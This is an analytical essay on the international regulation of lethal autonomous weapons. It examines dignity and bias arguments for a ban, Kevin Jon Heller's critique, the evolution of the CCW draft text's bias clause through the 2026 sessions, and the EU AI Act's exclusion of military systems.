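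The dignity argument also fits awkwardly with a ban only on weapons that target people. If it is wrong for a soldier to die without anyone considering him, the driver of a tank that an autonomous drone destroys has the same complaint as a rifleman. The ICRC accepts that its ethical concerns apply to all autonomous weapons that endanger people and says only that they are "most acute" for those that target people directly. Using a weapon that searches for human bodies perhaps shows more contempt than using one that searches for vehicles, but the difference is one of degree. The dignity argument therefore supports a wider ban than the ICRC proposes, or at least a rule limiting autonomous weapons to unmanned targets such as missiles. The ICRC's proposal makes better sense on practical grounds, since states already accept a similar distinction in the mine treaty, which bans mines triggered by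 people but not those triggered by vehicles.

### From bias to a ban

Stop Killer Robots gave states another reason for the same ban. Speaking for the coalition at the GGE on 4 March 2026, Lauren Barnard said that steps can mitigate but not eliminate algorithmic bias, and that in life-and-death decisions the consequences for groups who already face discrimination would be extremely grave. She said one key reason to prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons is "to remove the possibility of such biased automated killing".

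Engineers usually argue that because some bias always remains, systems need more testing and repair. That is reasonable for a program that screens loan applications, but an army cannot reverse a death. If some bias will survive every repair, and each resulting error may kill someone, then on this argument states should not build autonomous weapons that target people.

If any remaining bias were enough to justify a ban, the same argument would rule out human infantry. Soldiers and officials are biased too, as the American signature strikes suggested, and no training eliminates their bias. The coalition still needs to show that a well-made weapon's remaining bias would be worse than that of the people it replaces, or too great to tolerate in any case, and nobody has the data to show either.

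The lack of data can also support a more cautious version of the argument. To measure a weapon's error rates among different groups of civilians, an army would have to test it on records of who was really a fighter, which hardly exist, or use it and count the dead. A government that can't learn how biased a weapon is until the weapon has killed people has a fair reason not to use it. This version doesn't depend on bias being impossible to eliminate, but it would no longer hold if someone found a reliable way to test these weapons before use.

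The ban would also remove less bias than the coalition's phrase suggests. Since it would not cover decision-support systems, an army could still let biased software choose the targets and have an officer approve each one at a glance, as reportedly happened with Lavender. A ban might even make such arrangements more attractive. However, the proposal to limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature would prevent one kind of bias that a ban on targeting people would not. The ICRC warns that a weapon designed to strike utility trucks used by enemy soldiers could easily hit similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. Where one community drives such trucks more than another, targeting the trucks would in effect target that community.

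### A weapon without bias

The ICRC's August call for a ban does not mention bias, which suggests that the case can be made without it. Suppose an autonomous weapon recognises enemy uniforms flawlessly, whatever the wearer's ethnicity, age or sex, and attacks 1,000 soldiers without harming a civilian. If 50 of the soldiers were unconscious or trying to surrender, it has attacked 50 people whom the law protects. An audit that compared its error rates between ethnic groups could still find them equal.

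The legal ground would be enough to justify banning a weapon like this, even without concerns about bias. The exception would be if armies could confine it to places where nobody would surrender or lie wounded, but no battlefield stays that way for long.

If engineers improved the weapon until it also recognised every surrender and every disabling wound, the legal objection and any complaint about accuracy would no longer apply. The danger of misuse by police forces and armed groups would remain, as would the dignity argument. The danger of misuse seems the firmer basis for a ban, because people who disagree about what dignity requires can still agree that a cheap machine for killing chosen categories of people is dangerous in the wrong hands. But because this argument is about consequences, anyone who relies on it has to weigh the deaths from misuse against any lives that the weapon would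 save when used lawfully. Only the dignity argument would justify banning the flawless weapon regardless of how many lives it saved or took.

### Heller's critique

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), the international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller argued against all objections to these weapons that rest on the decision to kill being a human one. Heller teaches at the University of Copenhagen and was then a war crimes adviser to the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court.

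His first objection is that critics treat the machine as if it were a person. He argues that an autonomous weapon decides nothing and that the decision to kill was made by the people who wrote the rule it follows, for example to fire if a camera image matches a database with a probability above 95% and otherwise to keep searching. This is persuasive against anyone who imagines a robot wrongly judging whether someone should die. It is less effective against the strongest form of the dignity argument, which is that nobody considered the individual because the machine decides nothing.

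Heller responds to that version too, arguing that many accepted weapons work the same way. Since the 1960s, helicopters have been able to drop the Mark 46 torpedo after a sonar contact, and it pursues any submarine within range. The CAPTOR, a Cold War mine moored in deep water, was built to detect Soviet submarines by sound and fire a torpedo at them. Gunners have long shelled areas without knowing who was in them. A B-52 crew at 25,000 feet does not consider the people below individually, and a victim could not tell whether a person or a program had released the bomb.

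The submarine examples don't count against the ICRC's ban, because a submarine is an object that is military by nature, and the proposal would still allow weapons that hunt for one. The shells and bombs are a more serious problem, because they kill people whom nobody has considered individually, and few critics of autonomous weapons want to ban artillery. A defender of the dignity argument might reply that an autonomous weapon selects a particular man and treats a description as reason enough to kill him, whereas a barrage doesn't pick anyone out, but it is hard to see why the man should mind being selected more. A better reply is that much of modern warfare already falls short of what dignity requires, and that this is no reason to go further. Heller anticipates a similar reply when he says that several of these objections are really objections to modern war. He may be right, but states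 have often restricted one new weapon without first giving up all the old ones.

Both sides compare autonomous weapons to landmines. A mine is an even greater affront to its victim's dignity than a drone, since it cannot tell a soldier from a child. The ICRC treats the treaty against anti-personnel mines as a precedent for excluding weapons that people trigger. But as the ICRC itself recounts, states banned those mines mainly because their effects were indiscriminate, and a weapon that could reliably tell soldiers from children would not have that problem. The treaty therefore shows that states can distinguish between targeting people and targeting vehicles, but not that they accept the dignity argument.

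Other critics have argued that a killer must be able to suffer for the act, or must risk his own life. Heller rejects both arguments. Soldiers in a firefight mostly think about surviving, and one drone pilot compared killing people to squashing an ant. Armies have spent a century using long-range weapons to protect their own troops while they attack. Heller also cites the legal scholar Jens David Ohlin, who suggests that a victim might prefer a machine because it would kill without discriminating by race, religion or nationality. Software has no hatred to act on, but a program that learned from skewed records could still single out one community.

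### Whether precise weapons could spare civilians

Heller's most important argument is that a ban based on dignity would forbid weapons that kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Like Arkin, he expects autonomous weapons to obey the law of war better than soldiers, partly because they will be more accurate. He cites three philosophers who imagine autonomous weapons cutting a conflict's civilian casualties from 10,000 to 1,000, and who write that this might well outweigh the objection that a machine does not act for the right reasons. Even Sparrow, who argued that nobody could fairly stand trial for such a weapon's acts, admits that fewer civilian deaths would make a strong case for using the weapons. Heller goes further and argues that the law would then *require* an army to use them, because Additional Protocol I obliges attackers to take constant care to spare civilians.

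His evidence on accuracy does not fully support his conclusion. He notes that identifying a soldier in uniform is object recognition, and that one Chinese company's software could sort photographs of consumer goods, including clothing, into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about as well as people do. Recognising objects is much harder on a battlefield, where there is smoke and mud and the enemy is trying to deceive the camera. Many fighters also wear no uniform, and recognising a uniform does not establish whether the person wearing it is unconscious.

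The ICRC also thinks autonomous weapons should be compared with other weapons that people use, rather than with human soldiers. It maintains that people who release a weapon without choosing its targets will always find the effects harder to foresee than people who choose what they attack. Neither the ICRC nor its opponents offer figures on this. The ICRC's more useful point is that armies could still use new technology to aim better if autonomy were limited. Sensors, guidance and recognition software can all help a person who still picks the target. For example, a drone could mark armed men on a screen, warn that one of them has raised his hands, and wait for the operator to decide.

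Precision is therefore a reason to reject the ban only if an autonomous weapon is more precise than a soldier who has the same cameras and software and makes the final choice, not just a tired soldier with a rifle. In many situations the soldier's review should help, though not if the soldier approves everything after a brief look.

The ban would restrict an army most when jamming has cut the link between a weapon and its operator. An army facing infantry in those conditions might fall back on artillery, which affects everyone nearby. If an autonomous weapon were shown to kill fewer civilians than artillery, the ban would lead to more civilian deaths, and its supporters would have to defend it on grounds of dignity or the danger of misuse. So far nobody has shown that, and the weapon would still have to recognise soldiers who were trying to surrender.

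## The United Nations draft text on autonomous weapons and its bias clause, 2021 to 2026

The ICRC's August 2026 proposal did not mention bias, but the draft it was meant to strengthen did. Diplomats at the CCW have discussed wording on bias since at least 2021. They began with a disputed reference to gender and race, and by December 2025 they had a clause on "unintended bias" that recommended action without requiring it. The prohibitions in the same draft are based on the law of war and do not depend on this clause.

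### From gender and race to "unintended bias"

In 2021 delegations disputed a reference to gender and racial bias and left it unresolved. The GGE ended that year without substantive conclusions because states disagreed on larger questions, such as whether to negotiate new law at all. Naming gender and race would let armies know which groups to compare when they test a weapon, much as NIST does for face recognition. But a clause limited to those two would not cover other groups, such as wheelchair users whose movements a weapon misreads.

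Canada, Costa Rica, Germany, Ireland, Mexico and Panama submitted a working paper on bias in 2024. The timing was good because the GGE had just begun a new mandate. According to the United Nations (2025), the group was to work out the elements of an instrument by consensus, without deciding in advance whether it would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, offered a first draft at the second session of 2024 and later described it as a synthesis of states' proposals. Neither the working paper's title, "Addressing Bias in Autonomous Weapons", nor the bias clause in the December 2025 text names a particular group of people.

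Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* describes two late changes to the clause. The phrase "prevent and mitigate" replaced "detect, correct or mitigate", and a specific mention of AI models was removed so that states would not limit themselves to those. The "or" in the old wording would have let a state detect a bias and do nothing more, and the new wording closes that gap. But it also drops "detect", the only word that called for measurement. The mention of AI models was back in the draft by September 2026, judging by the amendments that delegations proposed to it.

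Because of the word "unintended", the clause would also not cover a weapon deliberately programmed to attack people by their identity, the kind Acheson feared. If the victims were civilians, the draft's ban on attacking civilians would apply instead. A weapon programmed to attack only enemy fighters of one ethnic group might fall under neither provision. In March 2026 Stop Killer Robots proposed the term "algorithmic bias", which would include deliberate bias.

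### What the December 2025 text prohibits and what it recommends

The text has five parts. They cover the definition of the weapons, the general principles of IHL, prohibitions and human control, measures to take over a weapon's life cycle, and accountability. The GGE on LAWS adopted it provisionally, on the understanding that nothing had reached consensus until everything had. The strength of the wording varies with the subject:

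| Subject | Wording |
|---|---|
| Weapons that are indiscriminate by nature or otherwise incapable of complying with IHL | Use prohibited |
| Weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires | Use prohibited |
| Attacks on civilians and civilian objects | Prohibited |
| Human judgement and control | "Needed" for compliance with the law; states "should" ensure it through listed measures |
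| Unintended bias and automation bias | States "should" prevent and mitigate both "as much as possible" |
| Individual accountability and the investigation of incidents | States "must" ensure both |

The prohibitions mostly apply existing rules to autonomous weapons, since an army may not attack civilians with any weapon. A biased weapon could still violate them. If it mistook so many civilians of one group for fighters that it could hardly tell the two apart, it might be indiscriminate by nature. If a hidden bias made its strikes unforeseeable, its users could not anticipate and limit their effects. In both cases the weapon would be unlawful because of the danger to civilians, whether or not one group faced more of it.

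The list that contains the two bias measures opens with the words "in addition to their legal obligations". This wording is odd because the list also includes legal reviews, which Additional Protocol I already requires of its parties. By the summer of 2026 the chair had changed the wording for legal reviews to "must" but kept "should" for the bias measures.

The drafters evidently regarded bias as one of several technical risks, to be handled alongside testing and training, rather than as the reason for regulating the weapons. Every prohibition would remain if both bias measures were deleted, as would the provisions on human control and accountability. With only the bias measures in place, an army could still release unbiased weapons over any area and for any length of time, within the limits of existing law.

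### The session of 31 August to 4 September 2026

The fullest public record of the GGE's last session is a series of transcripts, the first of which on this subject is the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Speech recognition software produced these unofficial transcripts, and they contain errors. At one point the chair appears to give the floor to "the distinguished representative of Slovakia, Robert", but the next speaker is from Stop Killer Robots. Many speeches also passed through an interpreter first, so a quotation may be slightly wrong even where the speaker's position is clear.

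The Philippine delegate said that some delegations regarded IHL as the only law these weapons need, while others wanted further safeguards because the weapons are so complex. Ireland was in the second group and called IHL "a floor, not a ceiling". It pointed out that earlier CCW protocols had gone beyond the general law, such as by setting engineering requirements for mines, and that many of the disputed paragraphs used only "should".

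On 2 September the United States objected to the draft text's clause on bias. Its delegate said that the paragraphs on bias and automation bias were "not related to IHL" and had no stated connection with the use of the weapons. The delegation proposed new wording rather than deletion. Under its version, states should mitigate unintended bias that may increase the risk that a weapon will identify, select and engage civilians or civilian objects. The proposal kept the references to data sets and AI models and added "other technological components". It dropped "prevent", which the delegation thought duplicated "mitigate", and "as much as possible", which it found unwarranted while states still had so little practice with these weapons.

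The United States suggested limiting the paragraph on automation bias, too, to risks of harm to civilians. It preferred, however, to move the subject to the measures on accountability, since automation bias is a problem of personnel. The United Kingdom found the second idea helpful, according to the United Nations transcript of the afternoon meeting. The move makes good sense because a commander who trusts a weapon too much needs training and a clear display of what the system can and cannot do, and the draft already recommended both under accountability.

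India and Turkey accepted the paragraphs as written, although both resisted other parts of the draft. India called the concepts very important and identified three kinds of bias in them: algorithmic, data and automation bias. Turkey had "no difficulty" with the wording because it was a recommendation and because "as much as possible" made mitigation a continuing effort rather than a guarantee. The United States had objected to the same phrase, which can mean either that a state must do everything in its power or that it need do only what it can manage. Turkey and the United States seem to have read it in opposite ways.

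Turkey added that the measures should not discourage AI models that can keep working under jamming, but did not explain how they might. A drone that has lost its link to an operator relies entirely on its own recognition software, so a strict rule on bias would restrict armies most under jamming, when they most want autonomy.

Ukraine, which has a stronger practical interest in such drones than almost any other state, took the firmest position. It argued that the clause should use "must" because mitigating bias is one of the precautions that an attacker or defender is obliged to take. This is a good answer to the American claim that bias has nothing to do with IHL. Suppose an army knows that its weapon mistakes the civilians of group B for fighters four times as often as those of group A, and that new training data would correct this. If it attacks without correcting the weapon, it has hardly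 done everything feasible to verify its targets.

The American objection is fairer as a criticism of the drafting. "Unintended bias" covers any skew in a weapon, including many kinds that the law of war does not address. For example, software might recognise one model of enemy tank better than another because its makers had more photographs of that model. The weapon's owner would want to fix this skew, but it harms nobody whom the law protects.

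Other delegations mostly wanted to keep the clause. Peru supported it but preferred "to the extent feasible" to "as much as possible", and Mozambique asked to retain both paragraphs. Mexico argued that possible algorithmic bias was a reason to test weapons in conditions that reflect real combat. Stop Killer Robots had warned in March that even realistic simulations would give reliable indications only for simpler, deterministic weapons, which follow fixed rules. If that is right, tests will be least informative for the learning systems in which bias is hardest to find.

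In September Stop Killer Robots asked states to keep both paragraphs as "a starting point" for deciding what rules are needed to address bias. It said the response to algorithmic bias that reinforces sexism, racism and ableism must include a ban on weapons that target people. The coalition and Turkey thus both accepted the recommendation, Turkey because it was mild and the coalition in the hope that it would lead to a prohibition.

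### What the American wording would change

Under the December wording, any unintended bias is a reason for action. Under the American wording, unequal treatment matters only where it endangers civilians. Four examples show the difference:

| Example of bias | December 2025 wording | American wording |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon mistakes civilians in group B for fighters more often than civilians in group A | Covered | Covered |
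| A weapon recognises a surrender less often when the soldier is disabled | Covered | Not covered |
| A weapon finds fighters in group B more often than fighters in group A | Covered | Not covered |
| Software undercounts bystanders from one group when it estimates the harm of an attack | Covered | Doubtful |

The most serious omission is soldiers who surrender, whom IHL protects although they are not civilians. The delegation that proposed the wording wanted to tie the clause to IHL, but the wording leaves out some of the people IHL protects. Replacing "civilians" with "protected persons" would solve most of the problem.

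Unequal treatment of fighters is harder to judge. If both groups belong to the enemy's army, the law permits attacking any of them, and an American lawyer could reasonably say that the weapon has wronged nobody. Someone who thinks bias is wrong in itself would disagree. If fighters from an ethnic minority died at twice the rate of their comrades because a camera detected them more easily, that person would want the makers to correct it. The American wording is based on the assumption that this kind of inequality is outside the CCW's scope.

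The proposed clause may not cover the last example, in which bystanders die because the software failed to count them. The clause refers to weapons that "engage" civilians, which suggests civilians whom the weapon has selected as targets, and the bystanders were never targets. The American sentence on automation bias refers more broadly to "harm" to civilians, so the delegation could have covered the bystanders by using "harm" in both places.

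In the earlier targeting example, the weapon struck 100 civilians in group A and 400 in group B. If it had struck 250 in each, the total would still have been 500, so an army could argue that the skew only moved the risk from one group to another and did not "increase the risk" to civilians. To rule out this argument, the clause would have to refer to the risk for any group of civilians rather than for civilians as a whole.

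The American version is better in one respect, because it is aimed at the risk to civilians. An engineer could satisfy a bare instruction to mitigate bias by making the weapon less accurate for group A, which would kill more civilians in that group. That change would not satisfy the American clause. The clause also gives testers a definite thing to look for, which is civilians whom the weapon has wrongly selected. The drawback is that the clause would be largely about accuracy, so an army could leave a disparity alone whenever it could show that the disparity put no additional civilians in danger.

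### The report adopted in September

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript for that morning, his overview of the main changes included none to the bias paragraphs, which suggests that he had not adopted the American wording. Armenia welcomed the draft's safeguards on bias that morning. In the afternoon Peru asked delegations to preserve the provisions on unintended bias and automation bias.

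Other parts of the text were dropped, including a paragraph under which states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. The chair removed it after Turkey asked him to, and Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Cuba and Germany regretted its loss. On the evening of Friday 4 September, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic device that lets a meeting run past its deadline while keeping its official end date. The meeting ended in the early hours of Saturday. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the Dutch foreign minister had announced consensus among 128 states. Consensus means only that none of them blocked the report.

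UNODA (2026) lists the adopted document as the GGE's final report. According to Human Rights Watch, the report affirms that human control and judgement are necessary for compliance with international law, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Human Rights Watch called the report significantly watered down and blamed Russia and the United States, among others. The final version cuts references to ethical considerations and to design and development. It also drops the terms predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, which many delegations had defended.

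Neither Human Rights Watch's list of deletions nor the chair's later summary of the report mentions bias. Both bias paragraphs were still in the draft a day before adoption, so some form of them probably survived. The two accounts do not show whether states kept the chair's wording, accepted the American proposal to limit the clause to civilians, or moved automation bias to the section on accountability.

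The accounts contain more about human control. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript from the following week, the chair described a requirement of control and human judgement, with details of how people exercise them and what measures states can take. The December text had "human judgement and control", but in the chair's order "human" applies only to judgement. On 3 September, a speaker from Nottingham University asked the chair to restore "human" before "control". Stop Killer Robots was less worried because it thought the draft still recognised that people exercise both. The change might matter in a dispute, because an army could claim that software that keeps a drone inside a set area is a form of control.

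Turkey gave the phrase an even narrower reading before the report was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, it asked the chair to put on record its statement that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control of a weapon at every phase of its use. Turkey's reading does not bind other states, but any of them could adopt it.

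Two of the cuts may matter more for bias than the wording of the bias clause. One removed traceability, which the British delegate explained as the ability to reconstruct a system's data and the logic behind its outputs. Without such records, investigators could not easily learn whether a weapon had selected members of one group more readily than another, and a state that had promised to mitigate bias might be unable to show that it had done so.

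The other is the report's narrowing from international law in general to IHL, as Human Rights Watch describes it. The chair used a slightly wider phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict". Rules against discrimination are most developed in human rights law. IHL also bans adverse distinction, but mainly for people under an army's control, such as prisoners and the wounded. If the report refers only to IHL, its supporters will find it harder to argue that unequal treatment is unlawful in itself, and easier to argue that inaccurate attacks on civilians are unlawful.

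### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE could only make recommendations, so it asked the convention's parties to endorse its text and decide by consensus how to continue the work. That decision fell to the Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on 21 November.

Meanwhile, supporters of a treaty had won large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. The Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a further resolution by 156 votes to 5, with Russia and the United States voting against. The committee voted on the subject again in October 2026, weeks before the Review Conference. These votes put political pressure on the opponents,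 but General Assembly resolutions do not bind states and could not change the consensus rule in Geneva.

Support within the CCW was also growing. In September Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations, including 70 parties to the convention, a majority of its members. By the middle of the Review Conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The two numbers are not quite comparable. JURIST describes the 98 as states supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, and a government that is open to negotiations may still reject the result.

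Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Ireland, Mexico and Panama had also sponsored the 2024 paper on bias. In September, Austria had told the other parties that they could settle the issue only by working towards a concrete outcome, not by adopting another mandate for discussion. It also complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes to the text at the last minute.

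The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that existing IHL governs the weapons. In September its delegate had seen no convincing argument for additional restrictions and said that each state should choose its own forms of human control. He also claimed that autonomous weapons can bring big advantages under IHL by reducing the harm of war, which is close to Arkin's argument. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report, also names Israel as an opponent of binding rules.

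European governments were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland belonged to the group of seven. Germany had joined the consensus in September but insisted that limits on making and transferring the weapons return in future negotiations. France stressed that the GGE's text was not a treaty and that states could refine it later. Norway called the September draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned that any further weakening would make it hard to accept. The United Kingdom welcomed the September report and wanted a new mandate with broad support, which in practice meant one that the United States and Russia would not block. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided over the conference, defended the eventual compromise as a "significant step forward".

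Under that compromise, the GGE has 2027 and 2028 to elaborate an international instrument by consensus. States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The mandate goes a little further than the previous one, which let the group formulate only "elements" of an instrument. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), based on an AFP report, attributes the reluctance to countries that have the technology, including the United States and Russia. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters the result was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

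The ICRC regretted that the conference had "failed to agree to a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for binding rules, and repeated its call for meaningful human control over the use of force. Stop Killer Robots criticised the mandate as diluted and said it would delay a ban on weapons that target people. Both objections concern the legal force of the future rules and the weapons they would forbid, so a stronger bias clause would not have addressed either.

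### Whether the clause helped or delayed agreement

The bias clause seems to have made little difference to the pace of the negotiations. It was not among the subjects that kept delegates in Geneva past midnight, as it should have been if it had caused serious delay. The chair held evening meetings on human control and returned repeatedly to the definition of the weapons, but he put neither bias paragraph on the list for special treatment. The United States proposed amendments to both paragraphs, but these were a small part of a long statement that objected to much of the draft.

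The case that the clause helped is stronger. India, Turkey, Ukraine, Peru and Stop Killer Robots disagreed about much else, but all could support it in some form. In a negotiation that requires unanimity, a paragraph nobody wants to delete has some value because it gives delegates something to show for their work. But agreement on bias did not bring them closer on anything else. Turkey accepted the bias paragraphs and still opposed any step towards a binding treaty. The United States could have got every change it wanted on bias and been no more willing to accept binding rules.

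States agreed on the clause largely because it required so little of them. It named no groups, set no maximum error rate and imposed no duty, so it is weak evidence that governments now see bias as part of what is wrong with autonomous weapons. It recommended against a fault that no army wants in its equipment, and did not restrict where or against whom states could use the weapons.

The clause could become more contentious in 2027 and 2028 if the instrument is binding. A state that must mitigate bias will want to know which groups to compare and whether to equalize false positive rates or precision, since the targeting example showed that a weapon usually cannot do both. Peru's small amendment may then prove the most useful, because the word "feasible" in "to the extent feasible" comes from the law on precautions. Military lawyers would have decades of argument about that word to draw on,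 whereas nobody has comparable experience with "as much as possible".

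## The European Union's AI Act and its exclusion of military systems

The UN draft only recommends that states act against bias. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, makes action against bias a legal duty for much civilian software, but not for weapons. The Act will require a company to examine its training data for bias if it sells software for screening job applicants, but not if it sells an army software for choosing whom to attack.

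### How the Act deals with bias in civilian AI

The Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few practices, including some kinds of social scoring and predicting from a personality profile alone whether someone will commit a crime. High-risk systems, such as software for hiring, credit scoring and many tasks in policing and border control, are legal, but their providers must meet detailed requirements. Makers of chatbots mainly have to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, and makers of most other AI software have almost no duties. General-purpose models have separate rules.

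Lawmakers were especially concerned about discrimination and privacy, according to Smuha's *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*. But the Act's bans do not depend on bias. A police program that predicted crimes from personality profiles alone would still be illegal even if its error rates were equal for every ethnic group.

Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. This requirement applies especially where a system's outputs feed back into its later inputs, the kind of loop that Bode warned of in targeting software. The data must also suit the place and setting where the provider intends the system to be used. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate and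 does not specify whether groups should have equal false positive rates or equal precision.

A provider cannot compare error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which group, and EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of that information. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive personal data to correct bias if other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the sensitive data afterwards. The amendment gives the same permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI, but does not oblige them to check for bias.

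Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their results and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on them too much. When a system identifies people by their faces at a distance, two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though national law can exempt the police and border guards. The article sets no minimum time for a check. An agency could give its staff 20 seconds for each alert, the time one Israeli officer said he spent on each of Lavender's targets, and still claim to have a human check.

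The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026 for uses such as hiring, policing and border control, but the amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The European Union said it postponed the duties because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. A system on the market before the relevant date stays exempt until its maker significantly changes the design, but high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

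### The military exclusion

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether the user is an army or a private contractor. The exclusion covers the whole Act, so such a weapon is exempt from the bans and the requirements on accuracy, documentation and human oversight, as well as the duties on bias.

Recital 24, in the Act's preamble, gives the reasons for the exclusion. The EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, whose agencies have their own operational needs and national rules. Defence policy has a separate chapter in the treaty and is subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI involved in the use of lethal force. The Act is also an internal market law that relies mainly on product requirements and market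 inspectors, which would be poorly suited to governing conduct on a battlefield.

The boundary of the exclusion is less clear than its wording suggests. Vogiatzoglou, in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, points out that national security is hard to separate from public security, which is ordinary police work and falls under the Act. A government might therefore try to avoid the Act by labeling a surveillance program national security. EU case law limits this tactic in other fields. If a state makes private companies help protect national security in an area that EU law covers, EU rules apply and the EU's court can review the state's actions. The Act's exclusion is broader because it applies regardless of who does the work, though Vogiatzoglou says a future ruling might bring it into line with the case law.

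### The same detector for border guards, police and an army

Suppose a company trains a model to find people in thermal images taken from a drone. The model draws a box around each person but does not identify them. The company sells it to border guards, a police force, and an army that builds it into an autonomous weapon.

| Use | High-risk duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Border guards look for people crossing at night | Yes |
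| Police look for a suspect in a field | Probably none |
| Police add software that identifies people by their faces | Yes, and live use in public places is banned with narrow exceptions |
| An army uses the detector in a weapon | None |
| The army lends its drones to border guards | Yes |

The border guards' version is high-risk because the Act's list includes systems for detecting people in border control. The company must examine its data for bias, document the design and provide for human oversight, although it may assess its own compliance. The border agency must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

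These duties probably don't apply to the police version. The Act's list of high-risk police uses covers tasks such as judging evidence and assessing who is likely to offend, but not detecting that someone is present. If the police add face recognition, the high-risk duties apply, and the police may use it live in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

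The AI Act does not apply to lethal autonomous weapons. Armies that use them must still obey international humanitarian law, and every EU member state is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, so each must carry out a legal review of any new weapon.

A company that sells one product to both border guards and armies must meet the Act's requirements for that product, although the Act does not cover the army's use of it. Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues observe in *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the Act could affect weapons indirectly in this way, because so much AI has both civilian and military uses. An army might therefore buy a detector that its maker had already checked for bias.

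Such a check would be of limited use to the army, because the harm from an error depends on what the system is for. Suppose the detector often misses children. A rescue drone would leave the children it missed behind, while a weapon that attacks whoever it detects would spare them. A weapon that attacks tanks but holds its fire when it detects people nearby would kill them. A company that tested the detector for border use would have had no reason to study its effects in either weapon.

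A military system comes under the Act when it moves to civilian use, even temporarily. Recital 24 makes the new user responsible for compliance, unless the system already complies. An army could lend its drones to rescuers after a flood with few difficulties, since searching for survivors is not on the high-risk list. Border guards who borrowed them would need to know how the maker had chosen and checked its data, which might be secret. The amended Act requires an original provider to share documentation and known faults with a company that turns its product into a high-risk system. But a manufacturer that has sold only to armies has never been subject to the Act, so it could argue that it has no such duty to the border guards.

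The ICRC worries that autonomous weapons will spread from armies to police forces and border guards. Under the Act, a sentry gun that detected people for border guards would be a high-risk system, and its maker would have to examine it for bias. The maker would not have to do this if the government classed the same gun as national defence.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has an AI treaty with a similar gap. CADE's *European Parliament backs EU accession to Council of Europe AI convention* describes the treaty as the first legally binding international agreement on the risks of AI. According to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the treaty covers public authorities and companies acting for them, and requires the parties to respect equality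 and the ban on discrimination.

Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention on AI excludes national defence. The drafters had little choice, because the Council's 1949 statute excludes defence from its work. Governments also need not apply the convention to national security, although the exemption is granted on the understanding that they will still respect international law, including human rights, and their own democratic institutions. The AI Act attaches no such condition. This makes little practical difference for weapons, since states must obey international law either way.

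### What the European Parliament has asked for

The European Parliament's resolutions do not bind member states, but they show how its position has changed. *European Parliament Passes Resolution Supporting a Ban on Killer Robots* (Conn, 2018) reported that 82% of members voted in September 2018 for a resolution calling for an international ban on LAWS. The resolution covered weapons without "meaningful human control over the critical functions of selecting and attacking individual targets" (quoted in European Student Think Tank, *Towards Comprehensive Regulation*, 2025), but not remotely operated systems.

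The European Parliament was more divided over a resolution of January 2021. The defence publisher Janes reports that it passed by 364 votes to 274, with 52 abstentions, and called for a ban on LAWS. But Digital Watch's *European Parliament adopts report on civil and military uses of AI* also reports that the Parliament would accept LAWS as a last resort if a person could take over at any time. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the ban covers only weapons that nobody can control.

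By January 2026, the European Parliament was mainly concerned with Russia's drones and Europe's shortage of its own. Its *Drones and new systems of warfare* (2026), adopted by 483 votes to 68 with 76 abstentions, asks member states to keep a "human in the loop" so that people have meaningful control over lethal force. It also calls for a binding EU framework for military drone operations, with ethical safeguards. The paragraph on human control mentions international humanitarian law but not bias or a ban.

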